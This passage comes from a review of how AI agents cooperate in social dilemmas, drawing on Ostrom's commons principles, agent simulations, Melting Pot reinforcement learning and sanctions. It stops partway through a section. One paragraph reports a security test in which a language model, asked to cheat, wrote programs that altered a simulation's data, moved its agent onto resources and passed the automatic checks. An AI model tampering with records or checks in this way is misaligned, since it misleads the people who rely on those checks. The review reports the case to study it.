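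In one model, the world can be in many states, and a contract can distinguish only between groups of states. It must apply the same terms throughout a group, even if the best action differs within the group. Suppose that, whatever mechanism the designer chooses, there are some states in which no best outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The model's main theorem is that selfish agents then always fall short of the best possible expected welfare.

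The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption, because if no best outcome is an equilibrium, every equilibrium is worse than the best. The substantive part of the argument is where Huang and colleagues show that the assumption holds in two cases. In one, defection leaves the same verifiable record as cooperation, so no fine or reward can depend on the difference. In the other, the gain from defecting is larger than any penalty the mechanism can impose. Both arguments are sound, and both conditions seem likely to arise with AI agents, whose effort may be hard to check and which may have little to forfeit.

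Economists disagree about how much incomplete contracts matter. Maskin and Tirole argued in 1999 that parties who cannot describe future events can still contract on the payoffs those events would bring, if they can estimate the payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. Hart and Moore, among others, questioned whether parties can make that commitment.

Repetition offers selfish agents another way to close the gap. Huang and colleagues tested hidden effort in one-shot games, where each agent chose both an action and an unobservable level of effort. In these games, a hard-working cooperator could tell from its own payoff whether its partner had also worked hard. If the two met repeatedly, they could use grim trigger to punish shirking that no outsider could verify. One of the study's scenarios pays 9 for defecting against a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. With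 hidden effort added as in the study, a continuation probability of 4/9 would be enough to sustain hard work by both. Prosocial agents also depend on seeing more than the contract covers, since the proof that they can close the gap assumes that they know which action is best in each state.

That proof also assumes that all the agents are equally prosocial, each maximising its own payoff plus λ times the group's total payoff. In the seven-agent public goods game, contributing a token costs an agent 0.77 and adds 0.6 to the group's total, so an agent with λ above about 1.3 contributes everything whatever the others do. If two such agents played with five permanent defectors, they would end each round with about nine tokens each, while each defector would have about 29. Selfish agents following a trigger strategy would stop contributing in response to the defections. Huang and colleagues acknowledge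 that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones and that a single defector can cause a collapse.

Their experiments used five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.1-Fast. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff (selfish) and others to maximise the group's (prosocial), and gave a third set neither instruction. In the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, pairs of agents negotiated contracts that a program then enforced, though the contracts could not refer to effort. Selfish pairs reached the best joint outcome in 39% of games and prosocial pairs in nearly all of them. Without hidden effort, the difference was only 16 percentage points and not statistically significant, which supports the theory.

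The loss in welfare was smaller than the 39% suggests, because a pair that only partly cooperates misses the best outcome but still earns something. With enforced contracts, selfish pairs earned 63% of what prosocial pairs earned without a contract, and 87% in the Stag Hunt.

The results for agents with neither instruction also weaken the case that developers must make agents prosocial. In the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, pairs of these agents reached the best outcome in 9% of games without a contract, 87% with an enforced one and 89% with an unenforced one. The prompt for unenforced agreements told agents to honour their commitments, which probably helped. The prosocial agents' near-perfect scores are less informative, because those agents could see all the payoffs and were instructed to maximise the total.

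Huang and colleagues also tested contracts on the GovSim lake. Averaged over all contract conditions, five prosocial agents caught about 120 tons more in a year than five selfish ones, and their lakes lasted about four months longer. Enforced contracts did not increase the total catch. But in half the runs the fish doubled predictably every month, so the agents could have written a perfect contract. Instead, they often set limits far too low, and they renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds with an inefficient contract in force. Better drafting could fix that without changing what the agents value.

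A prosocial agent might help a mixed group by changing the others' behaviour. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *You Only Align Once* that, in a team version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one aligned agent could spread cooperation to untrained agents through conversation alone. This kind of persuasion would not work on a program that always defects.

In slides for a workshop, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Huang's, argue conversely that aligned individuals are not enough and that groups also need designed rules. As a remedy for exploitation, Huang and colleagues suggest that agents inspect each other's source code before working together and turn away any that are not prosocial. This would combine the two approaches, since the check would itself be an institution. It would be fairly easy to run when prosociality is a line in a prompt, as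 it was in these experiments, but much harder when prosociality comes from a model's training.

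## What kept human commons going, and has it been rebuilt in software?

Fines and contracts work only if somebody writes the rules, watches for breaches and takes on the burden of enforcing them. Many human communities that share a fishery, a forest or a water supply have had to solve these problems for themselves. Elinor Ostrom compared such communities in *Governing the Commons* (1990) to find out why some of their institutions lasted and others did not.

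Most policy advice at the time was either to put the resource under state control or to divide it among private owners. Ostrom replied that neither the state nor the market had been uniformly successful, and that some communities had governed their resources for long periods with institutions that resembled neither. Her cases also include communities that failed to do this, among them fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka.

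Her objection to state control was partly about information. Suppose two herders share a meadow. Each earns 10 if both hold back, and a herder who overgrazes while the other holds back earns 11. A fine of 2 would be enough to deter overgrazing if the authority never made mistakes. But if it fines only 70% of overgrazers and wrongly fines 30% of those who hold back, then holding back earns 9.4 on average and overgrazing earns 9.6. If both errors are equally likely, the authority must be right more than 75% of the time for the fine to work. The herders may be able to see who is grazing what more easily than the authority can.

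### Water under Los Angeles

The case Ostrom knew best was the groundwater basins around Los Angeles, which she had studied as a graduate student in the 1960s. Cities, water companies and landowners pumped from the same basins. If they took out more than flowed in, the water level fell, and near the coast seawater could seep in and ruin the basin for everyone. The law made this worse, because pumpers could strengthen their legal claims by pumping more, and those that held back risked losing their rights as well as their water.

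In the inland Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena sued about 30 other pumpers in 1937. State engineers surveyed the basin for the court and worked out how much water it could safely supply. To avoid a long trial with an uncertain result, nearly all the pumpers agreed to cut their pumping by the same proportion. The court made the agreement binding, and an official called a watermaster measured and reported what each party pumped. Pumpers nearer the coast later set up public districts, which could tax pumping to pay for refilling the basins.

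About 15 years after Ostrom's study, a colleague asked her why she was so sure these institutions still worked. She had no good answer, so her student William Blomquist went to check. He found that the pumpers' institutions were still effective and that the basins were in much better physical condition.

The pumpers worked out the rules themselves, but they relied on the state for the court, the survey and the legal power to create districts. Somebody also had to pay for the first lawsuit, which would benefit every pumper. Pasadena was the largest pumper and had the most to lose, so it had a reason to pay even if the others didn't.

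### Eight principles

Ostrom and her colleagues gathered references to thousands of case studies and selected a much smaller set with enough detail to compare. The lasting institutions shared general features, which Ostrom summarised in eight design principles, rather than particular rules such as a standard quota or fine.

1. Clear boundaries establish who may use the resource and where it ends. Without them, members who hold back may only be leaving more for outsiders.
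2. The rules fit local conditions, and what members may take fits what they must contribute. A limit of ten tons each suits five fishers on a full lake of 100 tons, but would nearly empty a lake of 60. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred people from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter, which neighbours could easily check.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. They often know things about the resource that an outside planner doesn't, and they have more reason to accept rules that they helped to write.
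4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. Monitoring makes cheating riskier, and it also reassures cooperative members that others are not exploiting them. In Törbel, the official who fined people for sending too many cows kept half the money, so enforcing the rule for everyone was also in his own interest.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences. A single mistake then does not end cooperation, as it would under grim trigger.
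6. Members have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. This helps them separate cheating from honest disagreement about what a rule means.
7. Outside authorities respect the members' right to organise. Otherwise, a member that loses a dispute can ask a higher power to overturn the rules, and nobody can rely on them.
8. Larger systems have several layers, with small groups handling local matters. Neighbours can watch each other cheaply, while a higher layer deals with problems that cross local boundaries.

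### How strong is the field evidence?

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, analysed 91 later studies relevant to the principles. They scored each study's support from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.73, slightly below "moderately supportive". Nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, while averages for the different types of empirical study ranged from 3.50 to 4.04. Much of the criticism therefore came from theoretical arguments rather than field evidence.

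They also coded 77 cases. A case supported a principle if the principle was present and the community succeeded, or if it was absent and the community failed. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as contradicting ones. The relationship was statistically significant at the 5% level for every principle except the eighth, which reached only the 10% level.

The 31 studies that never mentioned the principles were slightly more supportive on average than the 60 that did, so the result doesn't seem to come from researchers who know the principles being quicker to find them in successful communities. The choice of cases is a more serious problem. *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (Frey, Keegan and Krafft, 2019) points out that case studies are biased towards successes. Cox and colleagues did include failures, but a community whose rules collapse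 within a year may leave nothing for a researcher to study. The correlation could also arise because people who already trust each other are better both at building institutions and at looking after a resource.

The principles are also more useful for describing an institution than for building one. For example, "clear boundaries" and "graduated sanctions" don't specify whom to admit or how large the first fine should be. An earlier version of the review was titled *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (2009).

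Online communities let researchers study many more institutions, including short-lived ones. Frey and Sumner (2018), in *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, compared 5,216 servers for the game Minecraft, each run by an amateur administrator who chose its rules. They measured success by the number of players who came back at least weekly for a month. Among larger communities, the successful ones had more rules, which covered more kinds of problems. This fits Ostrom's view that institutions must match their surroundings. But the successful communities also relied more on rules that concentrated power in the administrator, which fits poorly with her third principle. The sample still excludes the quickest failures, about 70,000 servers that did not last a month.

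### Six principles as executable rules

*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) turns the first six principles into rules for software agents, written in the event calculus, a logic for working out which facts hold after a series of events. For example, an agent's request for resources takes effect only if the agent is a member, has not already made a request that round and is not under a sanction. Any agent can still take resources without permission, but the rules count this as misconduct.

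Pitt and colleagues then built a simulation based on these rules. Each run started with 100 members, 20 outsiders and a full pool of 10,000 units, and lasted up to 500 rounds. When resources were plentiful, members wanted about 4,500 units a round in total. The refill rate changed every 50 rounds, and in lean periods it was at most 3,500 units, so members could not always take what they wanted.

The experimenters added the principles one by one. The first established who was a member and provided resources for checks on outsiders. The second had an agent called the head allocate resources, either by serving a queue until the pool ran out or by giving out equal rations. The third let members vote on the allocation method each round, which an outside program otherwise chose every 50 rounds.

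Under the fourth principle, a monitor checked either 10% or 1% of members each round, and each check took 50 units from the pool. Members were expelled after a first reported offence unless the fifth principle was on, which imposed suspensions of five, ten and then 15 rounds before expulsion. The sixth let members appeal, and an appeal succeeded if nobody had reported the member in the previous 30 rounds. The seventh held automatically because the simulation had no outside authority, and Pitt and colleagues left the eighth for later work.

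In the harder setting, half the members were non-compliant and could take up to 20% more than their allocation. Accidental error also made 5% of members take more or less than they intended. In both settings, half the outsiders took resources illicitly. Each row of the table covers 100 runs, and the rows for fully compliant members use the higher rate of checks on outsiders. Welfare is the total amount the agents obtained, as a share of the theoretical maximum.

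| Non-compliant members | Principles switched on | How long the institution lasted | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | All runs ended around round 140 | 30% |
| None | 1–2 | A fifth lasted more than twice as long | 39% |
| None | 1–3 | All lasted to the end | over 99% |
| Half, plus accidents | 1–3 | Four-fifths ended before round 140, the rest soon after round 300 | 38% |
| Half, plus accidents | 1–4 | Very few ran out, but well over 50 members were gone | 50% |
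| Half, plus accidents | 1–5 | None ran out | 77% |
| Half, plus accidents | 1–6 | Very few ran out, and more members stayed | 79% |

Monitoring alone saved the resource but lost many of the members who were supposed to benefit from it, including some whose only offence was an accident. Graduated sanctions prevented most of these losses. Appeals kept more members in but also let some deliberate offenders off, which is probably why a few runs failed again.

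Monitoring could also do more harm than good. When every member complied, checking 10% of them each round emptied the pool before round 150 in all 100 runs. The checks used 500 units a round, about a ninth of what the members wanted. Checking 1% was much safer. But when half the members broke the rules deliberately and none did so by accident, checking 1% failed in every run, while checking 10% saved the pool in 70% of runs. A designer therefore needs some idea of how many agents are uncooperative before deciding how much to monitor.

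The results of Pitt and colleagues don't support their conclusion that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting electronic institutions. Compliant members needed only the first three principles, and the experimenters always added principles in the same order, so they never tested the later ones without the earlier ones. The apparent benefit of voting may also come from speed, because members could change the allocation method every round, while the outside program followed the same decision process but acted only once every 50 rounds.

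The non-compliant agents were also fairly easy to deal with. If half the members take 20% too much, the group takes at most 10% too much, whereas the greedy fisher in the earlier lake example took three times its share. After a suspension, an agent could become more compliant, so the simulation partly assumed that sanctions reform offenders. It also assumed a completely reliable monitor.

### Members that can be copied

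Ostrom based her theory on what she called "fallible, norm-adopting individuals" (quoted in Cox and colleagues). AI agents are also fallible, but they differ from villagers in ways that affect several of her design principles.

Copying an agent can undermine both limits on membership and majority voting. Suppose five fishing agents with different owners divide a catch of 50 tons equally and decide their rules by majority vote. If one owner registers five more copies of its agent, the group has ten members, each with a share of five tons. That owner now gets 30 tons instead of ten and controls six of the ten votes, though no agent has broken a rule. The group could prevent this by assigning shares and votes to owners instead of agents, if it can tell who owns each agent.

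An agent can escape graduated sanctions by changing its identity. In the simulation by Pitt and colleagues, an expelled member could never rejoin. But Johnson (2026) notes in *Deliberative Curation* that AI agents can get new identities at almost no cost. An expelled agent may therefore return and be treated as a first offender.

Small first penalties are especially weak when an agent can reoffend under a new name. In the seven-agent public goods game, withholding a token gains an agent about 0.77 tokens, so a fine of 0.2 for a first offence still leaves it about 0.57 ahead. In a small village, embarrassment may deter a person even when the fine is too small to. An AI agent may feel no embarrassment, but criticism can still change what it does, as it did with some of the selfish newcomers in GovSim.

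Lack of memory is easier to deal with. Johnson points out that an agent may not remember a sanction from the previous round, so the system must enforce the penalty by restricting access. A suspension protects the resource even if the offender learns nothing from it. The institution can also include an agent's record in its instructions each round, or notify the owner, who can remember the sanction and change the agent.

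If the monitor, the jury and the accused all run on the same model, they may all make the same mistake. Human communities rarely face this problem to the same degree. Ten votes from copies of one model provide much less independent evidence than ten votes from different people.

One advantage of software over a village is that a program controlling access to a shared resource can refuse requests above the quota, whereas a fishing authority usually has to catch offenders after the fact. Frey and colleagues warn, however, that code applies rules literally and copes badly with situations its designers did not anticipate. Because a program will enforce even a badly set quota strictly, Ostrom's principles on changing rules and settling disputes become more important.

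### Proposals for agent societies

Researchers don't agree that Ostrom's principles are the best starting point for large populations of AI agents. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, argues that her framework is too focused on particular configurations of rules to cover everything an internet-wide society needs. He instead uses the theory of the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every viable society must obtain resources, pursue collective goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Combining these four functions with each other gives 16 kinds of institution, which Ruan divides into 64 smaller functions.

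Ruan applied this checklist to OpenClaw, an ecosystem of independently run agents, and found public evidence for at most 19% of the functions. The checklist may help designers notice missing functions, but Ruan did not test whether adding them would make agents more cooperative, and a low score matters only if Parsons's list is the right one. Ruan presents the scheme as a design specification rather than a prediction of how agents will behave, and accepts that deceptive agents will try to get around its institutions.

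Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, stays closer to Ostrom. He treats her principles as ways of changing the games that people and AI agents play inside a firm, so that players gain more by cooperating. This position is also theoretical, and he does not test it with working agents.

Johnson comes closest to a test, with a protocol for a knowledge base that many agents write and review. An entry normally goes in if nobody objects. If somebody does, reviewers can discuss the entry and then vote in secret. Votes from reviewers with good records count for more, and an arbiter decides unclear cases. Offenders face warnings, limits on their activity, suspension and eventually a ban. The protocol quarantines agents that seem broken rather than malicious, so that their owners can repair them.

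Johnson simulated 100 agents of seven types, including honest, lazy, malicious and broken ones, and ran each setting 30 times. When 40% were honest, 82.6% of the entries that the protocol accepted were good, compared with 79.1% under simple majority voting. When only 25% were honest, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Hiding votes until everyone had voted made the largest difference. When agents could see earlier votes, accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points in both settings, because some agents copied whichever voter had the best reputation.

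These agents were simple programs rather than language models, and Johnson did not simulate the no-objection rule or the arbiter. Johnson modelled discussion as a fixed improvement in the participants' judgement, but it had no statistically significant effect on accuracy.

The protocol's graduated sanctions, the part closest to Ostrom's work, are also untested. Johnson reports that no agent broke enough rules to trigger even the first sanction, and that removing the sanctions did not change the results. But he also reports that 3.3% of honest and broken agents in the milder setting received sanctions at the second level or above. These claims contradict each other, so the simulation gives no usable estimate of how often the protocol would sanction the wrong agent.

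## What have reinforcement learning agents shown in Melting Pot and similar worlds?

The agents that Pitt and Johnson simulated did what their programmers specified. Reinforcement learning agents learn their behaviour by trial and error, so they may get around a rule in ways its designer did not foresee. At each step, such an agent receives an observation, usually a small picture of its surroundings, and a neural network gives each possible action a probability. The network also estimates how much reward will follow. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat an action in similar situations if it brought more reward than estimated, and less likely if it brought less.

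A reinforcement learning agent gives less weight to distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a common setting in this research, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The agent also has trouble telling which of its earlier actions caused a late reward (the credit assignment problem). Both problems make social dilemmas hard to learn, because taking too much is rewarded immediately and does its damage later. The other agents are learning too, so behaviour that earns reward early in training may stop earning it later.

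### Cooperation and punishment as moves

In the sequential social dilemmas that Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2017, agents have to learn both whether to cooperate and how. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) gives the rules of two that researchers often use.

Commons Harvest resembles the fishing lake. Agents walk around a grid and get one point for each apple they eat. How soon an apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain within two squares of it.

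| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowing each step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2.5% | 40 steps |
| 2 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 steps |
| None | 0 | Never |

Cooperating here means leaving apples uneaten when a patch has few left. An agent on its own has no reason to eat a patch's last apple until the game is nearly over. When other agents are present, one of them may eat the apple it leaves.

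Clean Up is a public goods game for seven players. Apples in an orchard grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, and stop growing beyond a certain level of pollution. Pollution builds up constantly. Agents can clean only what is close to them, so a cleaner has to leave the orchard while others stay and eat.

Agents in both worlds can punish each other by "zapping" with a beam. In Clean Up, this removes the target from the game for 50 steps. Even when firing the beam carries no penalty, aiming takes time that the agent could have spent eating. An agent can also zap a hard-working neighbour to get its apples, and under the rules, this has the same effect as zapping a free-rider.

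Early reinforcement learning agents often used the beam to compete, as in the 2017 study by Perolat and colleagues. Some maps in that study had areas with a single entrance, where agents learned to keep others out. As Agapiou and colleagues explain, exclusion turns one difficult shared problem into several easier individual ones. An agent that controls an area suffers the whole loss from overharvesting it, so it learns restraint. The apples survive, but the agents outside get few of them. Taking turns could in principle produce as many apples with less inequality, but Agapiou and colleagues had never seen agents spontaneously learn to take turns.

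In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues tried changing what the agents wanted. They gave agents an aversion to inequality, borrowed from behavioural economics. If rᵢ is agent i's own reward, eᵢ is a running average of its recent rewards and N is the number of agents, it learns to maximise

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over the other agents j. The α term works like envy, lowering the agent's reward when others are ahead. The β term works like guilt, lowering it when the agent itself is ahead.

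Guilt helped in Clean Up because free-riders received an immediate penalty for their extra apples, so they no longer had to connect their behaviour with a shortage much later. Envy helped more in Harvest, because envious agents zapped those that took the most. One envious agent among five was enough to improve the group's results.

In a mixed population, guilt restrains only the agents that have it, so selfish agents can leave the cleaning to them. Envy gives an agent a reason to act against selfish agents, but also against those that were just better at finding apples. Both motives also depend on developers building them in. Other researchers have changed the game instead of the agents' motives, for example by adding contracts or learned taxes.

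### Putting trained agents among strangers

Agents that train together can adapt so closely to each other's habits that they do badly with anyone else. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests to detect this. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority or the majority on the road, and needs them to drive safely either way.

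A Melting Pot test works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a substrate, which is a world without its inhabitants: the map, the objects and the rules. Clean Up is one.
2. The researcher trains a group of agents, the focal population, in that substrate, using any method.
3. Melting Pot supplies a background population of agents that the focal agents have never met.
4. A scenario puts some of each into the same substrate. The focal agents' training is over, so they can adapt only as far as their existing behaviour allows.
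5. The score is the average reward of the focal agents. Rewards to the background agents do not count.

Melting Pot tests focal agents in resident mode, where they are the majority and must cope with a few unfamiliar agents, and in visitor mode, where they are the minority and must fit in with established conventions. The 2022 version has over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios.

Each scenario is therefore a small mixed population in which the experimenters control which agents are uncooperative and how. They train background agents by rewarding particular events, such as cleaning, and then combine the resulting behaviours with short scripts. One such agent cleans only while others are cleaning. Four of the Clean Up scenarios show how much the right behaviour depends on what the other agents do.

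| Focal agents | Background agents | What works for the focal agents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 that spend most of their time cleaning, whatever happens | Eat apples and leave the cleaning to the others |
| 4 | 3 that never clean | Clean together, so that apples grow faster than the free-riders can eat them |
| 3 | 4 that alternate between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 of eating | Clean while the others eat |
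| 6 | 1 that cleans only if at least two others do | Have at least two agents clean some of the time |

An agent that always cleans would do poorly in the first scenario, and one that never cleans would do poorly in the others.

Agapiou and colleagues trained three types of learning agent for a billion steps per substrate. They also trained "prosocial" versions of two types, which shared their rewards during training. In Clean Up, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than agents that moved at random. Yet across all substrates, prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones.

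One reason had already appeared in the 2021 experiments. In a world based on the Stag Hunt, two types of prosocial agent did about as well as their selfish counterparts while training among themselves, but their scores fell closer to the random level among strangers. Having trained only with each other, the prosocial agents had no practice in dealing with defectors. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, which let defectors exploit them.

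Practice with the same partners may not be enough to produce cooperation, though. To estimate the best possible score in each scenario, Agapiou and colleagues trained agents with that scenario's background population, each to maximize its own reward. In the Clean Up scenario with three free-riders, these agents did no better than random, even after a billion steps with the same free-riders they faced in the test, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the failure. Each agent's incentive to leave the cleaning to others probably explains it, though the agents may also have struggled to discover how cleaning leads to reward.

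### The contest

In 2023, researchers entered agents in a public contest on four Melting Pot worlds, including Clean Up. In *Melting Pot Contest*, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 scenarios with secret background agents. Eight teams beat the best earlier agents.

The winning entry used a separate set of hand-written rules for each world instead of learning. Its makers refined the rules by watching where they failed, and included a way to tell the entry's own agents from strangers. Among the leading teams, high scores often coincided with low rewards for the background agents, especially when the agents followed hand-written rules. In one recorded game, two focal agents eliminated the only stranger and then divided the territory.

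The background agents were kept secret, so teams could not tune their entries to particular ones. Entries could still cooperate with their own side at everyone else's expense, and the scoring rewarded this because it did not include how the background agents fared. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that future contests should use several measures of welfare. They also found that the top two teams did very well in a few worlds and badly in others, possibly because the final scenarios were too similar to the practice ones.

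A later analysis suggests that the ranking was a poor measure of social skill. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used labels for the abilities each scenario required, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following conventions, to estimate how well each entry did with and without those demands. The higher-scoring entries did especially well when a scenario required none of the abilities, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The estimates for individual abilities are rough, because some labels applied to only a few scenarios and others always appeared together. For example, the scenarios labelled as requiring ostracism were exactly those labelled as requiring action under time pressure.

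The company in the self-driving example could repeat the contest's mistake. If it measured only how quickly its own cars arrived, it might reward them for cutting off other cars.

### How a pointless rule can help

A beam becomes a sanction only when agents use it against those who break a rule. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) examines how agents might learn to do that. Each population had 12 learning agents, and eight of them played in each 1,000-step game. They gathered 24 types of berry, with each berry worth four points. One type was poisonous and, after a delay of 100 steps, cut the value of every later berry to one point. The delay made it hard for an agent to learn which type was responsible.

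The experiment compared three conditions. The first had no rule. In the second, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it was marked by a change of colour that the others could see. The third added a "silly rule", which made one harmless type of berry taboo as well. Whenever one agent zapped another, the punisher lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target was marked as a rule-breaker, the punisher also received 35 points and the mark disappeared.

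| | Punisher | Target | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zapping a rule-breaker | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Zapping anyone else | −20 | −35 | −55 |

A poisoned agent earns three fewer points for each berry it eats. A correct punishment therefore benefits the group only if it keeps agents from eating about seven berries while poisoned, and a wrongful punishment always leaves the group worse off.

The agents never learned to avoid the poison without a rule. When there was a rule, they first stopped zapping innocent agents, then got better at zapping rule-breakers. Only then did they begin to avoid the forbidden berries, because they had no reason to obey the rule until others could enforce it.

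The silly rule sped this up by creating more violations early on, which gave agents more chances to practise spotting and zapping rule-breakers. Later in training, agents under two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries than agents under one, even though twice as many types were forbidden. They also spent less time poisoned. Some populations with a single rule relapsed into zapping innocent agents, while those with the silly rule did not.

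The gain in total reward was temporary. After correction for multiple comparisons, it was statistically significant only in the third and fourth tenths of training. Köster and colleagues suggest that the burden of enforcing a useless rule may have cancelled out the benefit later. The silly rule tended to help more when the poison acted more slowly or the game had more players, though not consistently.

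The experiment leaves out much of the problem of designing institutions. The game supplied the rules and marked the offenders, so agents didn't have to agree on a norm or investigate breaches. It also rewarded agents for punishing, which removed the second-order free-rider problem. And eating the poisonous berry mainly hurt the agent that ate it, so the taboo helped agents avoid a harm they hadn't learned to recognize. A rule against overfishing has to stop agents from doing something that benefits them.

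### Learning what the group disapproves of

Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues removed one of these aids in 2023 by letting agents work out the norms for themselves. Their agents learned separately, but each could see every punishment in the group. Part of each agent learned from these examples to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and the agent received an extra internal reward for punishing in line with the group's apparent standards. When these agents played together, they developed shared norms.

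Allelopathic Harvest, one of the test worlds, has 348 berry plants in three colours and, in Melting Pot, 16 players. Plants ripen faster the more of them share a colour, and three times as fast when all 348 match as when the colours are evenly mixed. Half the players get two points for a red berry and one for any other, while the other half prefer green. If all the plants are red, players who prefer green get one point per berry instead of the 1.33 they would average with an even mix, but they get three times as many berries, so they earn more than twice as much. A norm against planting the wrong colour can therefore help everyone, even though the choice of colour is partly arbitrary.

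The method suits agents with different owners, who may be willing to publish a record of sanctions but not their agents' rewards or inner workings. It doesn't ensure good norms, because the classifier learns what agents punish, whatever their reasons. If hostile agents do most of the punishing, the others may learn to join in. The motivation to punish with the group is also designed into each agent, so an owner who wants a free-rider can leave it out.

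Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, combined a given rule with a built-in motive to enforce it. A detector examines each agent's actions or rewards and labels it compliant or defective. Compliant agents then learn to maximise

own reward − B × average observed reward of the agents labelled defective,

where B sets the strength of the boycott. With B = 0.5, an agent will give up one unit of its own reward if this costs the average defector more than two. This resembles the envy in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, except that it targets only those who seem to have broken the rule.

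Sun and colleagues kept eight of ten agents compliant and compared the payoffs of the other two when they complied or defected. They report that the boycott made it a Nash equilibrium for both to comply. But the eight had no choice about joining the boycott. Boycotting can reduce an agent's own harvest, so an owner would do better to leave it to the others, and the experiment doesn't show how to keep a majority taking part.

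### Language models that write the agents

By 2026, researchers could skip much of the trial and error by having language models write the agents' programs. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) used this method to control ten agents in Clean Up and in Gathering, an apple-picking game from the 2017 paper on sequential social dilemmas. The model wrote a Python program and revised it three times using feedback on its performance. In one version, the feedback was only the average reward per agent, while in the other it also included the four measures that Perolat and colleagues had proposed. Gallego instructed the model to maximise reward in both versions.

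The table shows the group's total reward per step, averaged over three runs of each version.

| World | Model | First program | Revised using reward only | Revised using all measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |
| Clean Up | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Gathering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Gathering | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |

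The extra measures made a clear difference on average only in Clean Up. Gallego explains that a low reward there can mean either too few or too many agents are cleaning. The extra measures help distinguish the two, because too little cleaning lowers sustainability and too much lowers equality. In the programs he examined, a model given only the reward assigned cleaning to fixed agents, while one given all the measures sent more cleaners as pollution rose. The explanation is plausible, but each version was run three times and the ranges overlap, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

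These groups were not mixed, because all ten agents ran the same program. If that program had left the cleaning to others, all ten agents would have been free-riders and no apples would have grown. Sharing one program therefore removes the social dilemma and leaves a coordination problem. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which adds a second level of automated search to Gallego's method, also has one program control every agent. Willis and colleagues did mix selfish and group-minded programs written by language models, but in much simpler games. A natural next step would be to put programs from rival owners into Clean Up.

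Gallego's security test came closer to a mixed population. He asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of cheating, and it wrote five programs that altered the simulation. One moved its agent straight onto the apples. Playing alongside nine agents that ran a normal, optimised program, that agent collected 1,000 points instead of 104. All five programs passed Gallego's automatic checks, which blocked dangerous commands but did not stop a program from changing data it was only supposed to read. Some attacks even improved the social measures. The model cheated because Gallego asked it to, but the test shows that an institution in software also has to protect the records and machinery it relies on.

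### From small networks to language models

The learning agents in Melting Pot were tiny by current standards. They saw an area of 11 by 11 squares and had a short-term memory of 128 units. They also began training with no prior knowledge, which makes them useful for studying incentives. If such an agent learns to free-ride, the cause must lie in the rewards and the training, because it can't be imitating something it read. A designer can also use these agents to search an institution for loopholes, since they will exploit any profitable one they find.

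Reinforcement learning agents' failures are harder to interpret. In Gallego's version of Clean Up, a simple learning agent with hand-made features scored −0.16, while the best program generated by a language model averaged 2.75. The learning agent's failure therefore reflected its limited abilities more than the difficulty of cooperating in that world.

The findings about norms may transfer least to language models. Silly rules helped because they gave agents practice at recognising and hitting offenders, which the agents had to learn from scratch. A language model can read the rule and call a function that imposes a fine, so it may gain nothing from that practice. It also already knows a lot about human norms, which could make useful rules easier to establish or lead it to apply one that does not fit. The small reinforcement learning agents cannot promise, threaten, persuade or lie in words.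 In GovSim, such talk got some selfish agents their way and led others to back down. The Melting Pot contest's successor, *The Concordia Contest*, uses language models, which have to cooperate through text despite competing interests and possible misunderstandings.

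## Do sanctions work, and who pays for them?

An LLM agent may be able to impose a fine with a single function call, but it still has to decide whether punishing is worth the cost, and the penalty has to make cheating unprofitable. If an offence brings a gain G, the chance of detection is p and the penalty is S, a self-interested agent has no reason to offend when

p × S ≥ G.

This deterrence condition assumes that the enforcer penalises only offenders. If it also penalises innocent agents with probability f, the condition becomes (p − f) × S ≥ G. The fine in Ostrom's meadow example does not meet this condition, because (0.7 − 0.3) × 2 = 0.8, which is less than the gain of 1 from overgrazing.

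### What it costs to deter one free-rider

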